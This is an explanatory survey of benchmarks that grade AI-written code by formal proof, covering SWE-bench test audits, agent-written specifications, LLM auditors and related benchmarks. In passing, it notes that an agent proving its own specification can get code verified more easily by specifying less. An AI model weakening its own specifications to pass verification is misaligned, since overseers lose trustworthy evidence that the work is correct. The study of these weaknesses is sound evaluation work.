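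Harmless differences may affect the lower figure as well. Even the example that Yu and colleagues chose to illustrate a wrong patch leaves some room for argument. The issue django-10973 requests a new way of passing the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program, through an environment variable. The developers' patch converts the password to text first:

```python
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # developers
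env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd                   # one of the agents
```

Environment variables must be text, so the agent's version fails if the password is set to an unquoted number, such as 12345. The original test uses only the password "secret", and 25 patches that don't convert the password to text passed it. The failure is real and easy to fix, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so one could also see the conversion as a precaution that a good programmer would take.

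They also applied their method to 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks in several programming languages and could strengthen the tests about as often as in SWE-bench Verified. If the hidden tests of the two benchmarks are about equally weak, weak tests alone would not explain why the other audit overturned more than twice the share of patches on SWE-bench Pro. This somewhat supports the idea that harmless differences account for part of the 72%. The comparison is rough because one study measured how many tasks had tests that could be strengthened, and the other measured how many patches were rejected.

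### Why adding tests never gives a guarantee

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that audits like these will keep finding faults no matter how many tests are added to a benchmark. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, an early benchmark of short programming exercises, they also found that about a third of the solutions that had passed were wrong.

In their statistical argument, a bug that affects a share ε of all inputs has a (1 − ε)^k chance of getting past k randomly chosen tests. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 gets past 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. If the single fail-to-pass test of a typical SWE-bench Verified task were a random input, it would have a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in ten.

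Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that programmers do not choose tests at random. Someone testing `clamp` would try numbers at the edges of the range, where mistakes are common. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the risk of the kinds of mistakes that people expect, but it is more accurate for those nobody thought of.

They also argue from the theory of computation that running tests cannot decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, because no algorithm can. A proof avoids this limit because the checker only has to follow an argument about one particular program. But that argument has to exist and somebody has to find it, so a correct program may never get a proof.

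Amrollahi and colleagues say that better tests would close many gaps in practice, but point out that they still could not guarantee a patch is correct. The lack of a guarantee does not show how many accepted patches are wrong, which only audits can measure.

The researchers' own experiment found no wrong program among those that passed their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote 342 small functions in Lean, and 382 of the resulting programs passed. The same models then tried up to 50 times to prove each passing program correct and, if that failed, up to 50 times to prove it wrong. They proved 66 correct and none wrong, and left 316 undecided. The researchers believe most of the undecided programs are correct. Tests may therefore be quite reliable for short, self-contained functions, and the high rejection rates for SWE-bench patches may have more to do with the size and complexity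 of real projects.

To show that the problem extends to real projects, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench, selected from about twenty attempts. One bug was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The old code compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of itself. SymPy's tests did not catch this, but the code violates the Lean specification.

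However, these were the tests that SymPy had before the fix. SWE-bench adds fail-to-pass tests, which the old code fails by definition. The six cases show how bugs get past a project's ordinary tests, but they are not evidence that wrong AI patches get past the hidden ones. The derangement specification is also incomplete, as its authors point out. It only requires every accepted rearrangement to be a derangement, so a function that rejects everything would satisfy it.

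## Why specifications written by the agent fall short

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 94% to 96% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when given one of BenchProofer's formal specifications. When it had to write its own, it resolved 84% to 86%, about the same as with no specification. It could nearly always write code that verified against its own specifications, so Ma and colleagues looked for the problem in the specifications.

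### Five properties of a good specification

Ma and colleagues judged each specification by five properties. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) proposed three of them, admissibility, soundness and completeness, for specifications of short programming exercises. Ma and colleagues added sound axioms and faithfulness because a fix inside a large project relies on existing functions and may change several places at once.

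| Property | What it requires | A specification of `clamp` that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The precondition permits every input the corrected code should handle | It permits only x ≥ 0 |
| Sound | Correct code satisfies the specification | It requires lo < r < hi, so code that correctly returns lo fails |
| Complete | No wrong implementation verifies | It requires only lo ≤ r ≤ hi, so code that always returns lo verifies |
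| Sound axioms | Each axiom is true of the real function and describes only code that the fix leaves alone | `clamp` calls `max`, and an axiom states that `max` always returns its first argument |
| Faithful | The specification covers all the behaviour the issue requires | The issue reports faults in `clamp` and in a function that clamps lists, but the specification describes only `clamp` |

### Half of the specifications fail

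To test specification writing on its own, Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the issue, the repository and a verifier. The agent had to write a specification and an implementation that verified against it, and any changes it made to the project's code did not count. It was told to check whether an incorrect implementation could still verify and, if so, to strengthen the specification. Three language models acting as auditors then voted on each of five properties, and a specification passed only if a majority accepted every one.

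| Share of 500 tasks (%) | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the audit | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Not faithful | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Not sound | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Not complete | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Not admissible | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Unsound axioms | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The main text's figure of 46.0% for Nagini is probably a little too low. The appendix reports four runs of this experiment under Nagini, in which 48.0% to 50.8% of the specifications passed. At least 499 of the 500 implementations verified in each run.

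Chance played a large part in the results. The agent's specification passed in all four runs on 118 tasks, in none on 139, and in only some on the other 243. When the agent fixed bugs unaided, only 54 tasks had mixed results. On the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the specification pass rate was 31.0% with Nagini, 35.5% with Velvet and 49.2% with Lean.

Across the four Nagini runs, the auditors rejected 1,002 of 1,997 specifications. They found 955 of these unfaithful, and 559 had no other fault.

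Faithfulness failures are the most common partly because of how the auditors applied the definitions. A complete specification should exclude every wrong implementation, but according to the appendix, the auditors asked whether it excludes the original bug. They can therefore call a specification complete and unfaithful if it rejects that bug but accepts a different wrong fix.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model describes individual functions correctly but covers too few of them. Missing functions probably explain only a minority of the failures. On 355 of the 500 tasks, BenchProofer's own Nagini specification models just one function, yet the agent's specifications for those tasks failed the audit about 47% of the time. By these figures, those tasks account for about two thirds of all failures. The agent may sometimes have modelled the wrong function, but it can also choose the right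 one and leave out part of what that function should do.

### A specification with a missing case

The agent did this twice on django-16667, the task about a date form that crashed on very large years. In one run it had to submit a specification, a verified implementation and a patch. The patch, which failed the hidden tests, treats a huge year like an impossible date. The specification has only two outcomes, success and fallback, while the developers' patch distinguishes three cases:

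| Date entered | Developers' patch returns | Agent's patch returns | Agent's specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | the formatted date | the formatted date | success |
| Impossible, such as 30 February 2023 | "2023-2-30" | "2023-2-30" | fallback |
| Year too large | "0-0-0" | "1234567821345678-1-1" | fallback |

Nagini accepted the implementation on the first attempt. The agent then entered the date from the bug report, got "1234567821345678-1-1" and took this as a sign that the crash was gone. It also compared its patch with its specification case by case and correctly found that they matched.

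The original code violates this specification because it crashes instead of returning anything. But the specification represents the fallback text by a single number, so the verifier cannot distinguish the right text from the wrong one. In the same run of 500 tasks, 69 submissions passed verification but failed the hidden tests.

In a separate run, the agent had to write only a specification for the same task. This time it included an axiom that distinguished three outcomes: success, an impossible date, and a number that is too large. But its postconditions again merged the two errors into one fallback. Nagini rejected the first version because of a misplaced parenthesis and accepted the second.

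All three auditors found this specification unfaithful but accepted it on the other four properties. They had tested the axiom on Python's real date function and used the verifier to confirm that a correct implementation passes and the original bug fails. They objected that code returning the wrong text for a huge year would also verify. In that run, 81 of the 500 specifications failed in the same way, with all three auditors objecting only to faithfulness.

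The objection is right about the hidden tests, but it is less clear that the issue requires this text. The passages of the bug report that Ma and colleagues quote describe the crash but don't say what the form should return instead. The auditors knew about "0-0-0" because they had the developers' fix, the names of the hidden tests and BenchProofer's own specification. They were told to treat this material as a reference and to accept any specification with the same guarantee, but the agent would still have had to guess the text that the developers chose. The faithfulness failures therefore probably include omissions of requirements that nobody could have found in the issue, and the paper does not separate these from careless omissions.

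### How reliable the auditors are

Ma and colleagues measured the auditors' reliability on the agent's specifications. They could not use BenchProofer's finished specifications, because the pipeline had already repaired the faults that auditors found.

The three auditors' votes on faithfulness in the specification-writing experiment had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. This measure of agreement is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Before nearly all of the 5,991 votes, the auditor had successfully used the verifier or tested an axiom on the real function at least once.

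A stronger model that had not seen any earlier verdicts later audited 2,000 other specifications, which the agent had written together with patches under Nagini. It judged each specification three times, and kappa rose to 0.86. About 7% of these votes had no usable tool result behind them. Most of those were rejections, but excluding them would change the overall rejection rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

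Judges with the same bias would also agree, so kappa measures consistency and not accuracy. The paper reports no comparison with human judgements.

When the agent submits its own specification with a patch, another panel in the same evaluation, made up of three models, compares the verified code with the patch. According to the appendix, the panel also checks that the specification faithfully reflects the issue. Under Nagini, it approved 1,687 of 1,693 submissions, whereas the stronger model rejected 58% of the specifications whose patches had passed the hidden tests.

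The two panels seem to have applied different standards. For django-11179, the approving panel accepted a specification that requires the identifier to be empty after a deletion and the reported count to be non-negative, but doesn't require the count to be correct. Its judges wrote that this matched the intent of the issue. The auditors ask whether a specification covers everything the issue requires, which is a much harder test. The reported rate of unfaithful specifications therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded.

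### The link between specifications and patches

The audit results predict whether a patch passes the hidden tests, which the auditors could not see. Ma and colleagues audited specifications that the agent had written together with patches in all three formal backends. On average, the specification failed the audit on 92.3% of unresolved tasks and 50.5% of resolved ones. Under Nagini, the difference comes almost entirely from two properties. Faithfulness failed on 94% of unresolved tasks and 56% of resolved ones, and soundness failed on 37% and 9%.

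These percentages do not directly give the chance that a patch is wrong once its specification has passed or failed. That chance can be calculated from the paper's figures by assuming that the agent resolves 85% of tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the calculation gives:

| | Patch passes the hidden tests | Patch fails them | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification passes the audit | 421 | 12 | 3% |
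| Specification fails the audit | 429 | 138 | 24% |
| All tasks | 850 | 150 | 15% |

A passed audit lowers the chance of a failed patch from 15% to about 3%, so it is good evidence that the patch will pass. A failed audit raises the chance only to about 24%, so roughly three in four of those patches still pass. The paper's own figures for Nagini are similar: 2.1% after a passed audit and 22.3% after a failed one.

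Many good patches come with rejected specifications partly because the agent had different instructions here, which allowed a specification to be incomplete as long as it represented the intent of the issue. A patch can also handle behaviour that its specification leaves out.

A difficult task could cause both a poor specification and a wrong patch, so the association does not show that better specifications lead to better patches. Ma and colleagues argue against difficulty as the explanation because the audit also rejects about half of the specifications on resolved tasks, and because the mix of failing properties differs between resolved and unresolved tasks. Neither point rules it out as the main cause. Comparing different runs of the same task would be a better test. The agent solved 70 tasks in some of the four Nagini runs but not in others, but the paper does not report whether the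 specifications were better in the successful runs.

The order in which the agent worked also makes a simple causal link less likely. It was told to derive the patch from the verified implementation, but in about three quarters of the runs under Nagini, it edited the project's code before it had one. A misreading of the issue could then produce both a wrong patch and an incomplete specification, as it did on django-16667. The higher scores with BenchProofer's specifications are better evidence of a causal effect, although those specifications also show the agent where to edit.

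It is also unclear whether the audit could screen patches for bugs that developers have not yet fixed. In the specification-writing experiment, the auditors saw the developers' fix. The appendix describes the later audit as the same procedure, but says that the judge sees the specification, the issue and a verifier. If the judge also saw the fix, nobody could run this audit on unfixed bugs.

### Other studies of specification writing

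*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 500 tasks and scored their specifications without language-model judges. Each model received the issue, the relevant code and the signatures of the functions that the fix changes. It wrote preconditions and postconditions as ordinary Python functions, which a test program ran before and after each call to the code. A specification passed if its checks held when the project's tests ran on the fixed code and failed when the tests for the bug ran on the old code. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 20.2% of the tasks.

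Ma and colleagues cite this result in support of their own, but the two studies found different kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the errors to problems with dependencies on other parts of the project, not to missing behaviour. They also used an older model than Claude Opus 4.8. Their test is easier in one respect, because a specification that rejects the known bug can pass even if it would accept another wrong fix.

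In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured missing behaviour more directly. Their benchmark has 100 problems in each of C, Java, Rust and Python, and a model must write its code against its own specification. People listed the requirements for each problem, and a program uses an SMT solver to check which ones the specification covers. A required result counts as covered only if the model's postconditions logically imply it. For example, a specification of `clamp` that requires only that the result r satisfy lo ≤ r ≤ hi does not imply that a number already in the range comes back unchanged. For preconditions, the implication is checked in the other direction, so a model gets no credit for excluding inputs it should handle.

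A problem counts as solved only if the code verifies and the specification covers every requirement. Qian and colleagues tested four models and also found that self-written specifications were a major bottleneck. More detailed specifications did not always lead to more verified code, and they point out that a more complete specification can be harder to prove. An agent that has to prove its own specification may therefore get its code verified more easily by specifying less.

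The proposed remedy, CodeNova, extracts the requirements from the problem text, translates them into the specification language, and checks the result for omissions before writing any code. CodeNova improved every measured score. On real issues, a list of requirements could help an agent remember what is in the report, but it could not supply a requirement like "0-0-0" if the report never mentions it.

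Specifications seem much easier to write for short exercises whose descriptions state everything that matters. Feng and colleagues' system reached 97.4% semantic accuracy on VERINA, a benchmark of small Lean programs. It writes about ten test cases for each problem and uses them to check the specification before writing any code. For each test, the precondition must permit the input, the postcondition must accept the expected answer, and a random search must find no other answer that the postcondition accepts.

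In one example, a program has to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list. A draft postcondition required only that the list have this property if the program returns true. The search found that the postcondition also accepted the answer false for the list [1, 2, 3], so a program that always returned false would have satisfied it. Tests of this kind also exposed faults in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and a similar benchmark, CLEVER.

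The same checks would probably have missed the fault in the agent's specifications of django-16667. Those specifications represent the returned text by a number, so the expected answer for a huge year would be the number for "fallback". The postcondition accepts only that number, so the specification would pass the checks even though it omits the text itself.

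## Other benchmarks that grade code by proof

Other benchmarks use a verifier to grade AI-written code. They differ from SWE-Proof in whether the code comes from a real project, who writes the specification, what has to be proved, and what connects the specification to the intended behaviour.

### Benchmarks that supply the specification

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) points out that most benchmarks that grade code by proof give the model a finished specification instead of asking it to write one. Vericoding, from 2025, has 12,504 specifications in Lean, Verus and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier). If `clamp` were a Vericoding task, the model would receive the precondition and the three postconditions and would have to write a function that passes verification against them. Because the benchmark has already settled what the function should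 do, the score measures only programming and proving.

VeriSoftBench has 500 theorem-proving tasks from 23 real Lean projects, which according to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026) include compilers, type systems and smart contracts. The projects' own developers chose the theorems, so nobody has to guess what they wanted. A model has to work with a project's existing definitions, much as an agent working on Django has to work with its existing code. Unlike Django's developers, though, these developers wrote their code with proof in mind.

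By May 2026, Aleph, an agent built by Logical Intelligence (2026), had solved 94% of VeriSoftBench. Logical Intelligence reports scores of 69% for Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Vero, from August 2026, consists of 43 repositories rewritten in Lean. Because the whole repository is in Lean, a proof can follow calls between functions, whereas BenchProofer often has to assume an axiom at such calls. The verified code is also the code that runs, so nobody has to judge whether a separate Python patch matches it. However, a proof about the Lean version applies to the original project only if the two behave alike. BenchProofer has the same problem with its rewritten fixes.

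### Benchmarks that also test the specification

Verina and CLEVER test whether a model can turn an English description of a small function into a Lean specification, a program and a proof. Both come with a reference specification for each problem and grade the model's specification against it. Verina uses a language-model prover to check whether the model's specification is too strict or too loose. This check is usually inconclusive, in which case Verina relies on tests. CLEVER accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, meaning that the same programs satisfy both.

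Aleph scored 100% on Verina, and the benchmark's authors confirmed the result. Logical Intelligence doesn't say whether Aleph also wrote the specifications or only the proofs.

CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. In its 2025 evaluation, systems had 600 seconds per problem, and the best completed every stage on only one. Sosso and colleagues ran three newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with tools for searching Lean's library and checking proofs as they worked. The best result was 59 problems solved end to end.

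The remaining failures had little to do with proving. This is what happened when the Claude agent wrote one specification per problem from the description alone and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Agent found an error in the reference | 66 |
| Both specifications were defensible but different | 22 |
| Agent found an error in its own specification | 9 |
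| Errors in both | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

After further runs and manual inspection, the researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark. On problems whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound, the agents' end-to-end success rates ranged from 75.2% to 96.2%.

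CLEVER's references had a high rate of errors even though people wrote them. Feng and colleagues, who automatically tested specifications against generated inputs, had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems. The agents found far more because they wrote a second specification without seeing the first and then had to account for every difference.

BenchProofer doesn't use this check, although it builds three formal specifications of each task. Trying to prove that the Velvet and Lean versions of django-11179 are equivalent would quickly show that only the Lean version covers deleting several objects at once. An auditor couldn't tell from this difference which version is right, but would know where to look.

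Requiring equivalence can also reject a reasonable specification, because a description often permits more than one. Suppose a problem describes `clamp` but doesn't cover the case where `lo` is greater than `hi`. One specification excludes that case with a precondition, while another requires the function to return `hi`. A program that returns `lo` in that case satisfies only the first specification, so the two can't be proved equivalent.

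Sosso and colleagues tried to get around this by asking the Claude agent to specify every reasonable reading of 105 problems it had not yet matched. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. An equivalence check can also accept meaningless specifications. If two specifications each demand something impossible, no program satisfies either one, so they count as equivalent.

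The language-model auditors in BenchProofer's evaluation can accept more than one reading, but their verdict depends on judgement instead of proof.

### Turning existing tests into theorems

In VeriBench, the model must translate a Python program into Lean and write a specification for it, so the Python program is the evidence of what the code is meant to do. These are reference programs, not changes inside a large project.

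Of these benchmarks, Galois' *FVSpec* comes closest to turning a test suite into proof tasks. Galois, a formal methods company, collected 11,039 property-based tests from real Python repositories and used a pipeline of three language-model agents to translate them into Lean. The benchmark has 9,415 tasks.

An ordinary test gives one input and the expected answer. A property-based test states something that should be true of many inputs, and a testing library generates examples to try. For `clamp`, a developer might write:

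```python
@given(integers(), integers(), integers())
def test_stays_in_range(x, lo, hi):
    assume(lo <= hi)
    r = clamp(x, lo, hi)
    assert lo <= r and r <= hi
```

The first line asks the library for three arbitrary integers, and `assume` discards the cases where the range is backwards. The translation is almost mechanical:

```lean
theorem stays_in_range (x lo hi : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ clamp x lo hi ∧ clamp x lo hi ≤ hi := by
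  sorry
```

The generated integers become variables that range over all integers, the assumption becomes a hypothesis, and the assertion becomes the statement to prove. The model being tested has to replace `sorry` with a proof. A successful proof covers every case the library could have generated.

Turning an ordinary test such as `clamp(5, 0, 10) == 5` into a theorem would achieve nothing, because the theorem would cover only one input and proving it would establish no more than running the test. Most of the hidden tests in SWE-bench are of this kind, so BenchProofer also needs the developers' patch.

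FVSpec needs no patch or bug, so it can use code that has never had a reported fault. It also takes the property from an assertion that a developer wrote, which is more direct evidence of intent than the English bug report BenchProofer has to work from.

But a property-based test usually describes a function only partially, because developers write such tests to catch mistakes. The one above detects the faulty `clamp` but accepts a function that always returns `lo`. Unlike a BenchProofer specification, which must reject at least the original bug, an FVSpec property comes with no known bug to reject.

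The two benchmarks also measure different skills. An FVSpec task requires a proof about existing behaviour, so a model can succeed without writing or repairing any program, whereas SWE-Proof requires the agent to change the project.

FVSpec still relies on language models to translate Python tests into Lean. Galois lists three difficulties: representing Python's behaviour in Lean, working out which logical property a test checks when it is written as a series of commands, and writing correct Lean. A small omission in the translation can also make a theorem impossible to prove. For example, if a test generates only numbers from 0 to 100 and the translation drops that limit, the theorem may be false.

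Galois measures quality by scoring how faithfully each translation preserves the test's structure, and the most common scores are above 0.5. Structural similarity is weaker evidence than running the reference implementation against the real patch, as BenchProofer does, because a translation can keep every step of a test and still get one comparison backwards. However, FVSpec has more than ten times as many tasks as SWE-Proof.

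### Proving that a library never crashes

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company, working with Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries. This is an application of verification and not a benchmark, but it also derives what has to be proved from existing tests, of a different kind.

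The tests come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds arbitrary data to a library and watches for crashes. For an image library it might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The test contains no expected image and requires only that the program finish normally whatever bytes it receives. Anthropic turned this into a formal statement that, for every input below 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

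The proofs are about the compiled RISC-V instructions, so unlike BenchProofer's, they don't depend on a language model's rewriting of the source code. They depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. All 239 proofs use the same model, so an expert can review it once.

Anthropic could state the property easily because it is nearly the same for every program. An image library shouldn't write outside its memory, and nobody needs a bug report to know that. But the proof shows almost nothing about whether the library does its job, since a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy the property.

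A no-crash property would miss most of the faults in the SWE-Proof examples. The faulty `clamp` never crashes. Neither did the original code of django-11179, which left an identifier in place, or that of scikit-learn-26194, which returned a threshold of 1.9. The property would catch the original bug in django-16667, where a very large year crashed a date form, but it would accept Claude Opus 4.8's failed fix, which returned the wrong text instead of crashing.

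Some fuzz tests require more because they contain assertions. A test for a compression library can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output matches the original input. A proof that this assertion never fails covers functional behaviour, and a developer has again supplied the property.

Claude could not prove some of the targets. It also patched the bugs it found, so some of its proofs apply to repaired versions of the libraries. Anthropic is releasing the specifications of the unproved targets and the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes.

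The table compares these approaches on the four questions. Vero is missing because its main difference lies in its code.

| | Code | Who writes the specification | What has to be proved | What connects it to intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Proof | fixes to real Python projects | BenchProofer's models, or the agent in some settings | a rewritten fix meets the specification | the real patch, the hidden tests and auditors |
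| Vericoding | standalone tasks | supplied | the model's program meets the specification | the model takes the specification as given |
| VeriSoftBench | real Lean projects | the projects' developers | a theorem from the project | the developers chose the theorem |
| Verina | short exercises | the model, with a reference for grading | the program meets its specification | comparison with the reference, mostly by tests |
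| CLEVER | short exercises | the model, with a reference for grading | the specifications are equivalent and the program is correct | a human-written reference |
| VeriBench | Python reference programs | the model | the Lean version meets the specification | the Python program |
| FVSpec | real Python projects | translated from developers' tests | the tested property is always true | the developers' assertion |
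| Anthropic's proofs | compiled open-source libraries | derived from fuzz tests | the program never crashes | nearly the same property for every program |

### What remains difficult

Current systems succeed on nearly every task when they are given a specification. Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench. On SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8 was given BenchProofer's specification and produced a verified implementation and a matching patch that passed the hidden tests on 93.6% to 95.0% of the tasks.

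These scores make proving look somewhat easier than it is. BenchProofer includes a task only after its models have proved the reference implementation correct, so SWE-Proof contains no task that they failed to prove. Anthropic chose its targets without knowing whether Claude could prove them, and some proofs failed. Finding a proof can still be the obstacle for large programs, even if it rarely is for a typical bug fix.

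Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the software becomes the bottleneck. They cite SysMoBench, which tests how well models write formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the code. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several machines, the model essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on Etcd's algorithm. The result passed every formal check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Another study they cite tested an agent on graduate-level mathematics. The agent's Lean statements compiled in 89.5% of cases, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

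Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a recent Anthropic experiment that tested how well Claude Mythos 5 finds bugs with and without being told which rule the code should obey. Researchers gave the model the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. In one method, the model wrote informal proofs that the code was correct and looked for the point where the argument failed. It found 8 of the bugs this way, and all 21 when it was also told the rule. With ordinary code review, telling it the rule raised the number from 11 to 20.

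This is strong evidence that the missing rule was the main obstacle. But the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug violated, which gave the model a hint about what to look for and probably where. A developer verifying a whole program would have to list many rules without knowing which one the code breaks.

Ma and colleagues can partly separate the two effects, because they also tested an agent that knew only which files and functions to change:

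| What Claude Opus 4.8 received besides the issue | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 85.0 |
| the location of the fix | 88.2 |
| a formal specification | 94.0 to 96.2 |
| an English specification (EARS) | 97.8 |

Location accounts for about a third of the improvement from a formal specification. The English document helped at least as much as the specification, so the agent passed more hidden tests because it had a description of the required behaviour, not because the description was formal. When the agent knew the location and had to write and verify its own specification, it succeeded on 89.6% to 92.0% of the tasks, slightly more than with the location alone, even though a patch counted only if it also matched a verified implementation. Writing a specification brought no clear gain without the location, so choosing which code to specify is probably part of the difficulty.

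Writing the specification is no longer very hard for short exercises, whose descriptions leave little out. In the CLEVER audit, the Claude agent wrote a defensible specification for 98.8% of the problems in at least one of its runs. By comparison, 46% to 61% of Claude Opus 4.8's specifications passed BenchProofer's audit. The two standards differ, because the agents in the CLEVER study largely judged their own specifications, though the researchers inspected Claude's results.

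Newer models are also better at inferring unstated rules. In the same bug-finding experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by reviewing code without hints, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of that increase comes from memory, since the later models recognised most of the bugs disclosed by 2024 without seeing the code. But the count also rose on the nine bugs that no model recognised, from zero to one to five. Better inference would help with requirements that a careful reader could find in the project's code, but not with a choice like the "0-0-0" in django-16667.
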